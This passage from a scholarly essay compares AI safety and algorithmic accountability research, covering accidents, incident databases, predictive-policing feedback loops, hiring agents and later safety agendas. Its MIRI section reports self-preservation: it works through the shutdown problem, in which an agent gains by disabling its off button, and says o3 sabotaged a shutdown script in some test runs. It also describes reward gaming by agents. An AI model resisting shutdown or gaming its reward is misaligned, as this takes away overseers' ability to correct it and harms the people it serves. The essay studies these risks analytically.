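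A middle view is that discrimination is an accident as long as the people responsible for a system neither want nor expect it, and stops being one when they learn of it and carry on. On this view, the hospital software's discrimination was probably an accident until the researchers contacted its maker. For the three companies in the study, discrimination by the face programs stopped being an accident by early 2018 at the latest, and Amazon had less excuse with each month that passed. Anyone who has used COMPAS since 2017 knowing about the error gap has accepted it, perhaps for good reasons.

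This is the most sensible of these positions, since it keeps the engineering insight without giving companies a permanent excuse. But it is awkward to apply, because the same outputs from the same program can stop counting as an accident once a manager reads about the disparity in a journal article. It also leaves open whose knowledge counts if an engineer knew about a disparity but the hospital that bought the software did not.

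### Uber, Tesla, Netflix and Watson

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problem categories from 2016 on systems that had failed in the real world, using one or two cases for each. Raji had worked on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, and both authors listed the AI Now Institute as their affiliation. The paper's references stop in 2020, so it does not cover language-model agents.

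For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two car crashes. In one, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, after its software failed to identify her because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had put an operator in the car to take over if necessary, but the operator was looking at a cellphone. Federal investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but "rarely did so". They named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight, which they blamed on its "inadequate safety culture", as a contributing factor. Raji and Dobbe, however, call that culture the official cause.

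The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the car neither braked nor warned its driver, who died. The driver could have overridden the system at any time. Investigators concluded that he had relied on Autopilot too much, and that the car had no effective way to check that he was paying attention. In both crashes, the design included a backup, but the people meant to use it did not behave as the designers had assumed.

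The example of negative side effects is Netflix, which had released customers' viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations. Researchers showed that they could identify some of the customers, one of whom sued, and Netflix canceled its plans for a second contest. Raji and Dobbe doubted that it would have done so without the unusually strong protection US law gives video rental records. They also wanted side effects to include harm done while building a system, such as collecting millions of photos of faces without permission or paying people badly to label disturbing images.

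For scalable oversight, they described a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained it on official guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a new drug for tumors with a certain mutation after a trial on 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors rewrote their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

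Raji and Dobbe concluded that failures are rarely just technical and that safety researchers pay too much attention to what the developer controls. Their cases support the first claim better than they refute the 2016 categories. The categories correctly describe what went wrong in both cars' software, but they leave out why nobody caught it, which matters for preventing the next crash. Raji and Dobbe add that these cars were in effect public tests and "*expected* to fail", which would put their failures outside the definition of an accident. Test cars in general are expected to fail, but Uber presumably didn't expect this particular death.

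The hospital software is a better example than Watson of how a convenient substitute can harm patients. Watson's developers mainly struggled to get the right data, whereas scalable oversight concerns objectives that take too many resources to check often.

The Netflix case is the most serious challenge to the definition of accidents, because the company published the records on purpose. One could answer that the privacy loss was not an accident, and that the definition doesn't have to cover other harms. But Amodei and colleagues had said that the real aim of preventing side effects was to avoid negative externalities, which are often deliberate, as when a company knowingly pours waste into a river. That aim gave them a reason to consider people who profit from a side effect, but their 2016 paper did not pursue it.

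On balance, the re-examination widens the categories rather than overturning them. Raji and Dobbe grant that the existing vocabulary "captures a range of the encountered issues" and ask for an expanded one. None of their four cases is about discrimination. Still, they demand that safety researchers consider everyone a system affects, and not only whether the system matches its design. That demand fits the hospital software very well, because the software predicted costs accurately, as its makers had designed it to do.

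### From accidents to incidents

Arnold and Toner took the middle view in 2021. They counted "unexpected racial and gender discrimination" and false arrests caused by face recognition as accidents, but treated deliberate discrimination as misuse. Their real examples of accidents included the biased hospital algorithm. They sorted accidents into failures of robustness, when a system meets unfamiliar inputs; failures of specification, when it pursues something subtly different from what people wanted; and failures of assurance, when nobody can adequately monitor or control it.

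One of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios could have come from an accountability report. A phone app for detecting skin cancer does very well in tests run mostly on data from northern Europe, and millions of Americans download it. It misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of Black patients die. Arnold and Toner grouped this with a missile defense system that mistakes a glare on the horizon for an attack, because both are failures of robustness. The fairness conflict in COMPAS has no obvious place in their scheme, because it can occur even when a tool is given ordinary inputs and has the goal its makers intended.

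CSET's analysts applied such distinctions to real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. They classified an incident as "deliberate or expected" if the system probably did more or less what at least one of the people or organizations responsible for it expected. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, they judged 72 incidents to be accidents and 4 to be deliberate or expected, and found the evidence unclear for 24. Race was a basis for uneven harm in 23 incidents and sex in 13.

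By that rule, the error gap in COMPAS should probably count as expected, at least after Northpointe had defended the score. The AI Incident Database has two entries on the software. *Incident 40* classifies the case as an accident and a near miss, but mostly because of a different complaint, that the pooled guesses of untrained people were right 67% of the time and COMPAS only 65%. *Incident 11*, on ProPublica's findings, records that the software did cause harm. The classification depends partly on which study prompted the entry.

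Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, now define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". They tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". The hospital software therefore belongs in the database whatever its makers knew, and so would a program that a government designed to discriminate.

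This suits a collection that now contains much fraud. A later classification in the AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a different snapshot of the same database, puts the intentional share at 51% and finds that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. With so many intentional incidents, "accident" would be a poor name for the whole collection. These counts use a different definition of intent from CSET's, however, so they don't show how much deliberate harm has grown.

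The new definition limits incidents to specific events. Atherton and McGregor want editors to be able to state what happened, to whom and in what setting. Failures in testing and studies of general patterns usually count as "issues" instead. *Gender Shades* would probably be an issue, since Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs on portraits without directly harming anyone. The hospital study also found a general pattern, but the AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 124*, presumably because a real hospital was using the software on its patients.

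Crashes meet this requirement more easily than discrimination does. A pedestrian's death has a date, a place and usually a police report. A patient whom an algorithm scored slightly too low has no way of knowing it, and even the hospital could find the bias only by comparing thousands of records. A database of events may therefore understate discrimination, even though its editors no longer consider whether anyone intended it.

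Other organizations have also stopped making intent a condition. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a 2023 framework, lists "bias and differential treatment" as a category of harm alongside injury and financial loss. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* still separates intentional harm, which includes "harm by design," from unintentional harm, but it covers both. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a similar approach in May 2024. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, including violations of human rights.

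Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, algorithmic discrimination can count as a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Freedom from discrimination is one of those rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and credit scores, have to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. This duty applies whether the discrimination was accidental or deliberate.

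Under the 2024 text, the reporting duty was to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act covers only discrimination that breaks the law. This rule is easy to apply to a hiring tool that rejects women for being women. For a risk score like COMPAS, a provider would first have to know whether the law requires equal error rates or equal predictive values, and the definition of a serious incident doesn't settle that.

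## Automated decision systems and intelligent agents as objects of concern

People who wrote about accountability mostly had in mind automated decision systems, such as the hospital software that scored Black patients too low, while people who wrote about safety mostly had in mind intelligent agents, such as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*. Both can have the wrong objective, but the software reads a patient's record and returns a score, whereas the robot repeatedly acts and observes the result. The choice of system matters because each type draws attention to different failures, and several important systems fit both descriptions.

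### A function and a policy

Mathematically, an automated decision system is a function that turns a person's record into a score, together with a cutoff. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 60, and an applicant scores 58. She can object that her record wrongly includes a debt she has repaid, that the function gives too much weight to her address, or that the cutoff is too strict. To make any of these objections, she needs an explanation of the decision. A loan officer who agrees with her can reverse it.

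An agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing an action aₜ at each time t based on what it has observed so far. The action changes the agent's surroundings, which produce a new observation and a reward rₜ. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Natural worries are that the reward is wrong or that the agent does damage while pursuing it. The agent may also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it earns no reward once it is off.

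*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* defines intelligent agents as "systems that perceive and act in some environment". The lender's software meets this definition, since reading a record is an observation and refusing a loan is an action. It is a special case of an agent because its decision about one applicant usually has no effect on the next applicant's record. The software therefore does best by getting each decision right on its own, and does not need to plan ahead. If its decisions do change later records, the function f no longer fully describes what the software does.

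The function does not include time, so it cannot represent a harm that builds up over thousands of decisions. The agent's formula treats the people the agent affects as part of its surroundings. A designer can subtract points for harming them, but the formula has no place for their objections. The remedies also differ, since an appeal can correct one past decision while the system keeps running, and a shutdown only prevents future mistakes.

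### The off switch in MIRI's agendas

MIRI released its first technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), in December 2014. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI gave the agenda this title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, on machine learning. The agenda takes its basic picture of an agent from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each turn, Hutter's agent receives one input and gives one output, which affects what its environment does next. The agent tries to maximize a reward that depends on its inputs.

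Soares and Fallenstein thought this picture too simple in two ways. It separates the agent from its environment, although a real computer is part of the world it acts in. And an agent that did very well by Hutter's standard would probably seize control of its own inputs, like the robot that turns off its camera. They wanted to score an agent by what happens in the world, such as how much diamond exists after it has acted. Even that is hard, because the designer thinks of diamond as an arrangement of atoms, and the agent may come to use a different theory of physics. The example involves no people, so it helps isolate the technical problem but doesn't help analyze a loan decision.

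People appear in the agenda mainly as operators who may need to correct the agent. In the "shutdown problem", the designer wants an agent that switches itself off when someone presses a button and that has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. This is difficult because an agent can score higher by disabling the button. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task, loses 1 point for disabling the button, and faces a 20% chance that its operators will press the button before it finishes. It can expect 80 points if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it.

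The designer could offer the agent points for shutting down. If the agent expects 100 points from continuing its task, an offer of 150 would lead it to press the shutdown button itself. An offer of exactly 100 would give it no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" works on this principle, and Soares and Fallenstein called it a partial solution. One weakness is that the agent also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

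For years, an agent resisting shutdown was a thought experiment. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave OpenAI's model o3 some math problems and warned the model that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This doesn't prove that the model was calculating like the agent in the thought experiment, since training it to complete tasks might have produced the same behavior as a habit.

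MIRI's second agenda defines an agent more broadly. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a system "has goals" if it is optimizing an objective function, and that they would sometimes call it an agent if it pursued those goals by "executing or outputting a series of actions". The word "outputting" means that the definition covers systems that only write plans. In one of their examples, researchers ask a machine for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. They might approve a plan to rent computers and search for remedies, and disapprove of one to build so many robotic laboratories that the biosphere suffers. The machine only gives advice, but it would be dangerous if the researchers misjudged its plan.

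MIRI also considered making agents less independent. The first three of its eight topics concern what it called "act-based agents", which would act on their users' short-term preferences instead of pursuing a long-term goal on their own. Such a system is closer to an assistant than to the goal-driven autonomous agent that people usually associate with MIRI.

### Who is subject to a decision

A month before Taylor and colleagues published, *Concrete Problems* contrasted systems that directly control the world, such as machines running a factory, with systems that only recommend, which it considered less dangerous. Accountability writers also treated recommendations as the minor case, but they were more concerned with software that makes decisions such as who gets a job. *Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2018 primer from the New York research institute Data & Society, noted that people were used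 to recommendations of products and songs, but that algorithms were now also making "big decisions about people's lives".

FAT/ML's "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" had already included decisions "made or informed by an algorithm", and its template distinguishes the users of a system from the "subjects of those decisions". The user corresponds roughly to an agent's operator, but MIRI's agendas have no counterpart to the subject, a person who neither owns the system nor instructs it but has a claim against it.

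Lawmakers adopted algorithmic accountability's focus on automated decision systems. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let the person contest the result and obtain human intervention. Laws can authorize other exceptions.

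The word "solely" gave companies an obvious way to avoid the law. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In the notation above, a company that computes f(x) is then covered even if someone else applies the cutoff.

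New York City chose a wider definition in a 2018 law that set up a task force on automated decision systems. The law defined these as algorithms that agencies use "to make or assist in making decisions". Solon Barocas and Meredith Whittaker were members of the task force. The definition was so broad that it could include an ordinary spreadsheet, and the members had trouble agreeing on what to examine. The task force reported in November 2019 without having received a full list of the city's systems.

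Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers" in the federal government. Officials must rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale. At the two highest levels, a human has to make the final decision.

The Canadian scale depends partly on whether the effects of a decision are brief and reversible or permanent. Safety researchers apply the same test to agents, as Amodei and colleagues did to the diving helicopter. A benefits office can similarly correct a wrongful rejection by repaying the claimant, but she may have lost her apartment by then.

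### Police patrols that generate their own evidence

In predictive policing, decisions change later records. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied PredPol in Oakland in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them, although survey data suggested that drug use was about equally common across the city. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the arrest records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

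They then simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and including the extra crimes in the data for the following days. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the loop with an urn. In its example, a police department has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every morning someone draws a ball, and the officer goes to the matching district. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same color if the officer finds a crime.

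If the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split of visits between the districts is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of them will end up with more than 90% of the visits. Early luck determines which district this is, and the police never learn that the crime rates are equal because they have too little information about the district they seldom visit.

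The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B then has 52.4% of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues assume it should get the same share of the police. The table shows what 10,000 visits would add to the records, depending on how the officer divides them between A and B.

| B's share of visits | New records in A | New records in B | B's share of new records | B's share after correction |
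|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 550 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 400 | 660 | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 100 | 990 | 90.8% | 52.4% |

B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the visits, so the new records raise its share of later visits until the officer goes to B every day. In a simulation with figures from the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, one district should have received 56.7% of the police but eventually received all of them.

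The last column shows the remedy that Ensign and colleagues proposed, which is to discard records from each district in proportion to how often the police go there. If the police spend 90% of their time in B, the department discards 90% of the crimes they find in B and 10% of those they find in A. That leaves 99 records from B and 90 from A, the true ratio of 11 to 10. The department can do this without changing the prediction software. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts were noisy but stayed around the right ratio. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the original problem, because those reports don't depend on patrols, but it doesn't remove it.

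The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in B than in A, they will find more crime in B for that reason, and the remaining records will still be wrong.

A PredPol representative responded to the Oakland study in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that the company did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) noted that Lum and Isaac had not used any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, reported that arrest rates for people of color were about the same with the software as without it. The Markup then obtained 5.9 million real predictions and found that they fell more heavily on neighborhoods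 with fewer white residents. The Oakland study is therefore good evidence that the loop can happen, but not that it happened in any particular city.

Each picture captures part of this case. PredPol advertised that it used only the type, place and time of past crimes and "no personal information about individuals", so there was no personal record x for anyone to correct. A man stopped by an officer in a targeted block had no score to appeal. Chicago's "heat list", however, named about 400 people. A police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, and warned him not to commit any further crimes, although he had no violent criminal record. Because the list named him, McDaniel could at least ask why he was on it.

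Describing a system as an agent makes the feedback loop easy to see, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Amodei and colleagues had described the same mechanism in online advertising, and Taylor and colleagues had imagined an enemy that disguises its tanks after learning that a machine can recognize them. But PredPol was a prediction program that nobody had designed to pursue a long-term reward. It became part of a feedback loop because police departments acted on its forecasts.

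The agent picture also suggests that the problem ends once patrols match crime rates, though residents of B might still object to the number of searches or prefer that the city spend the money on something else. Ensign and colleagues came from the accountability side, and two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the FAT/ML principles. But they took the urn from theory common in reinforcement learning, so they evidently didn't regard the two ways of thinking as rivals.

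### Experiments on people who didn't volunteer

A hiring tool has a milder version of the same problem because the employer, like the grocery chain, never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The employer could explore by hiring a few of them anyway.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes a way to correct biased data while limiting losses from mistakes. A company with a cutoff of 60 might accept a random tenth of applicants who score between 50 and 59, but nobody below 50, because mistakes lead to larger losses further below the cutoff. Amodei and colleagues had used the same phrase, "bounded exploration", for letting a robot experiment within safe limits. This safety technique can also make decisions fairer by correcting data that underrates a group.

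*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) described how exploration burdens the people subjected to it. It was presented at the FAT/ML workshop in November, five months after *Concrete Problems* came out. Companies had long tested different versions of their websites on users, but Bird and colleagues argued that it was new for software to design and run such tests by itself, including in transportation and healthcare, where large populations depend on it. The paper's research project page, Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), complained that there had been very little debate about such systems, even among scientists.

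Bird and colleagues judged these experiments by three principles from medical research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (keeping their risk low), and justice (distributing the risk fairly). The safe exploration methods in *Concrete Problems* serve only beneficence. The paper recommends checking risky actions with a human, but that human is the agent's supervisor, not the person the agent would experiment on.

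Justice can conflict with efficient learning. Some common learning methods experiment most where the data are least conclusive. Suppose a clinic's software is choosing between two text messages that remind patients of appointments, and has data on 9,000 English speakers but only 100 Spanish speakers. The data already show which message works for the English speakers, so nearly all further experiments will be on the Spanish speakers, who will miss more appointments in the meantime. They also stand to gain the most, because without the experiments the clinic would never learn what works for them. A limit on total harm wouldn't settle whether this is fair.

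Other researchers tried to measure the problem. *Ethical Bandits* (2017) used Yahoo click records to examine whether standard exploration methods discriminate against minorities, and what it would cost a company to prevent this. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), which cites Bird and colleagues, studies how the presence of one group of users can make a learning system worse for another.

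### Recommender systems

Recommendations were a minor case for both groups, but a recommender system has features of both an automated decision system and an intelligent agent. Each time someone opens a video app, the system scores thousands of videos for her and shows those with the highest scores. The ones she watches become part of her record. After a year and thousands of repetitions, both her record and her tastes may have changed.

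Suppose an app shows a user one angry political video, which she watches, then two the next day and five the day after. It is hard to say which decision she could appeal, because no single choice harmed her much or was clearly a mistake. For this reason, SSRC's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* argues that tests for bias suit judgments that should be impartial and independent of one another, such as court sentences, but can't be used on algorithms that adapt to people's behavior.

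Stuart Russell made recommenders a leading example of misaligned AI in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Concrete Problems* does not mention this side effect on the user's mind in its remark about limited harm from recommendations. Russell's argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly any real system responds to it.

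*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, gives better evidence that the objective is wrong. The researchers compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for its users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry tweets and more hostility to political opponents. When asked, users did not prefer the political tweets it had chosen. Auditors can therefore audit a system that adapts to its users, as long as they compare whole feeds and ask people what they wanted.

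Article 22 probably doesn't apply to a recommended video, because one video rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This lets users switch off recommendations based on profiling, rather than appeal a particular decision.

### Agents that interview applicants and handle claims

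Companies now use language-model agents for work that automated decision systems used to do. A recruiting agent can read applications, send candidates questions, interview them, rank them and arrange the next meeting. The applicant is still the subject of a decision, but much of what matters to her happens before that decision.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested one such agent in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more of the applicants were still in the job after a month. Of those given a choice, 78% chose the AI. The transcripts suggest that the agent drew out more information relevant to the job.

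These results are good for applicants on average, but they don't fit the function f, which takes a record x that already exists. Here the agent's questions helped create the record, so an applicant would have had a worse record if the agent had failed to ask about her best experience. She could correct a false statement in her file, but she would have trouble finding out that the agent had left out a question.

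The rules that California's privacy agency completed in September 2025 show why this matters. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, must tell people beforehand and explain the logic on request. They must also let people opt out, though in many cases they can offer an appeal to a human instead. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, so they don't cover cases where a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

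The agency had considered a broader version that also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Under the final version, the recruiters in the experiment would probably count as the decision-makers, so an employer using the same arrangement in California would owe applicants nothing under these rules for the AI interview. By contrast, the state civil rights regulators' employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes or facilitates a decision. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years.

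Both definitions could miss a harm that arises in insurance claims handling. Suppose an insurer's software agent receives 1,000 claims. It pays 700, rejects 100 and asks the other 200 claimants for more documents. Of those 200, 120 reply and are paid, and 80 give up. The rejection rate is 10%, but 18% of claimants are not paid. The 80 who gave up have no rejection to appeal, and an auditor who compares rejection rates between groups won't count them. If the insurer rewards the agent for keeping costs down, the agent may learn to ask for documents more often, even if nobody intended it.

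A safety researcher would see a badly chosen reward here, and an accountability researcher would see people who lost money without an explanation. The insurer needs both kinds of expertise. It has to change the reward, or the agent will find another way to discourage claimants, and it has to find the 80 people and pay those with valid claims. The distinction therefore still describes two sets of questions about one system, but it no longer separates two kinds of system.

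The two sets of questions also require some of the same evidence. To find the 80 claimants, an auditor needs a record of everything the agent did, not just its final decisions. Mallah (2017) listed "detailed audit trails" among the ways to monitor an AI system, in a map of safety research that draws on *Concrete Problems*, the 2015 priorities and MIRI's two agendas. The FAT/ML authors asked for documentation so that outsiders could examine a system's behavior.

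Tests that treat an agent as a simple function are still useful when its task is narrow. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) that language models favor résumés they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The researchers found this by comparing scores, as an auditor of a credit score would. But applicants who hear about the result will start using the employer's model, which will change the résumés the employer chooses from.

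Courts also use the word "agent" in an older sense, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening software and that all of them had rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had handed over to its software the traditional job of rejecting candidates. On this theory the agent is the company that sells the software, which can be sued for damages. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim.

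## How later safety agendas kept or moved the boundary

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed fairness among six related problems and referred readers to other people's work on it. Safety researchers have since written several more agendas, some hosted by governments, with a hundred or more contributors. Most still leave discrimination to others. The exception is an international report from January 2025, which classed bias as a malfunction alongside loss of control, though its writers dropped the subject a year later.

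### The Asilomar principles, 2017

Before its second large conference, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, the Future of Life Institute surveyed the participants and turned their answers into a draft list of principles. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a point entered the final list only if 90% of the scientists agreed with it. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 principles and no formal statement of scope. The first principle comes closest to one, with the goal of creating "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence".

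The list is much broader than *Concrete Problems*. It covers privacy, weapons, courts and the sharing of wealth, and it ends with five principles on longer-term issues, including superintelligence. None of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination. The closest is the eighth, which requires any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A court could satisfy it by having an official check the explanation for every score, even if the scores had the unequal error rates that ProPublica had found in COMPAS eight months earlier. Under the eleventh principle, AI should be compatible with human dignity and rights. A lawyer could read that as ruling out discrimination, but it doesn't define a problem for researchers to work on.

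Because each principle needed 90% support to be adopted, the absence of one on discrimination is harder to interpret. Such a principle could have won 80% support and failed, or nobody may have proposed one. Still, the participants agreed that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", and a rule against discrimination seems unlikely to have divided them more.

### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety, 2021

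John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped revise its list five years later in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The new paper defined ML safety as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being rare events with severe consequences. It focused on cases where more capable systems would probably be less safe, or where the problem would get harder during the 2020s.

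They chose four problems: robustness to unusual events and attacks, monitoring, alignment with human values, and "systemic safety". The last means using machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, for example by repairing insecure software. This moved several of the 2016 paper's related problems into the main agenda:

| Related problem in 2016 | Where it stands in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Security | Inside, as part of robustness and of systemic safety |
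| Abuse | Inside, as the detection of malicious use |
| Transparency | Partly inside, as the search for hidden functions and the effort to make models honest |
| Policy | Mostly outside, apart from tools to help leaders make decisions |
| Privacy | Outside |
| Fairness | Outside, except as a value for machines to learn |

Fairness also got less space than before. The 2016 paper had given it a question and six references. Hendrycks and colleagues named it in one sentence, along with policy, privacy and ethics. They said they "strongly support" research in all four areas and left them out "for purposes of scope". They cited one paper, on a method for equalizing error rates between groups. Its first author, Moritz Hardt, had run the first FAT/ML workshop.

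Their definition partly explains the choice. A hospital program that underrates Black patients isn't a long-tail risk, because it does so every working day. But a fault that excludes 1,000 patients a year from a care program does as much harm over a decade as a single accident that excludes 10,000. An emphasis on rare disasters gives the accident priority even when the totals are equal.

Fairness reappears in the part on alignment, where Hendrycks and colleagues listed it with wellbeing among the values that models should learn. They also wanted models used in legal settings to learn the law. But a model could pass an exam on discrimination law and still rank women's applications lower. They acknowledged this gap between knowledge and behavior in general terms, observing that sociopaths have moral awareness without moral inclinations.

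On incentives, the 2021 agenda is closer to the AI Now reports than *Concrete Problems* was. Hendrycks and colleagues described companies that lied about cigarettes or invaded their users' privacy, and warned that maximizing wealth with advanced machine learning "may sharply exacerbate inequality". Campolo and colleagues had made a similar argument about lenders who profit from bias. But Hendrycks and colleagues directed all of their proposed alignment research at the technical problems that would remain "even if societal issues are resolved".

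### The Singapore Consensus, 2025

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had drafted the 2015 priorities with Daniel Dewey, were on the planning committee, and Steinhardt also contributed. The resulting document still uses two questions from the 2015 priorities, "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

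In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) covered only technical research and excluded policy research. They focused mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. They stressed that technical solutions for these systems were necessary but "not sufficient" for safety.

The focus on general-purpose AI has a large effect on which cases of discrimination are covered, although the criterion has nothing to do with fairness. COMPAS, the hospital software and the programs in *Gender Shades* each do one job, so they fall outside the main focus whether or not discrimination counts as a safety problem. A general-purpose language model used to interview job applicants is covered.

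The 2025 consensus has no section on bias, even for general-purpose systems. Song and colleagues suggested nine subjects for field tests, including inequality, deepfakes, privacy and education. They also wanted researchers to study how a system's specification can respect the law, which would include discrimination law where it applies.

They came closest to the subject when they discussed systems that affect many people. Because people disagree about how AI should behave, they called balancing preferences "fundamentally unsolvable", but noted that institutions have accepted ways to manage disagreement, such as voting. This answers the question of who "we" are more practically than the 2015 letter did, but it doesn't protect minorities. If 90 of a lender's 100 customers vote for a rule that makes the other ten pay more, the ten may still have a good complaint of discrimination, even though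 the vote followed the accepted procedure.

### Bias as a malfunction

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed biased outputs, along with deepfakes and scams, among the harms AI was causing. The full report followed in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, an early signer of the 2015 open letter, chaired the 96 experts who contributed. The writers included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*.

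Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also covers only general-purpose AI, and aims to identify its risks and ways to reduce them. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use. It divides malfunctions, which cause harm that users don't intend, into reliability issues, bias and loss of control. Bias is therefore roughly where Amodei and colleagues would have put discrimination in 2016 if they had applied their looser definition of an accident to it.

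The section on bias mentions known cases in narrower systems, namely face recognition, predictions of reoffending and healthcare tools. It then cites newer evidence that language models respond differently to African American English than to standard American English, and that models screening CVs often favored white women's names over Black women's. It also gives the example of a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which will not work as expected if its developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. That example would have fitted easily into *Concrete Problems* as distributional shift.

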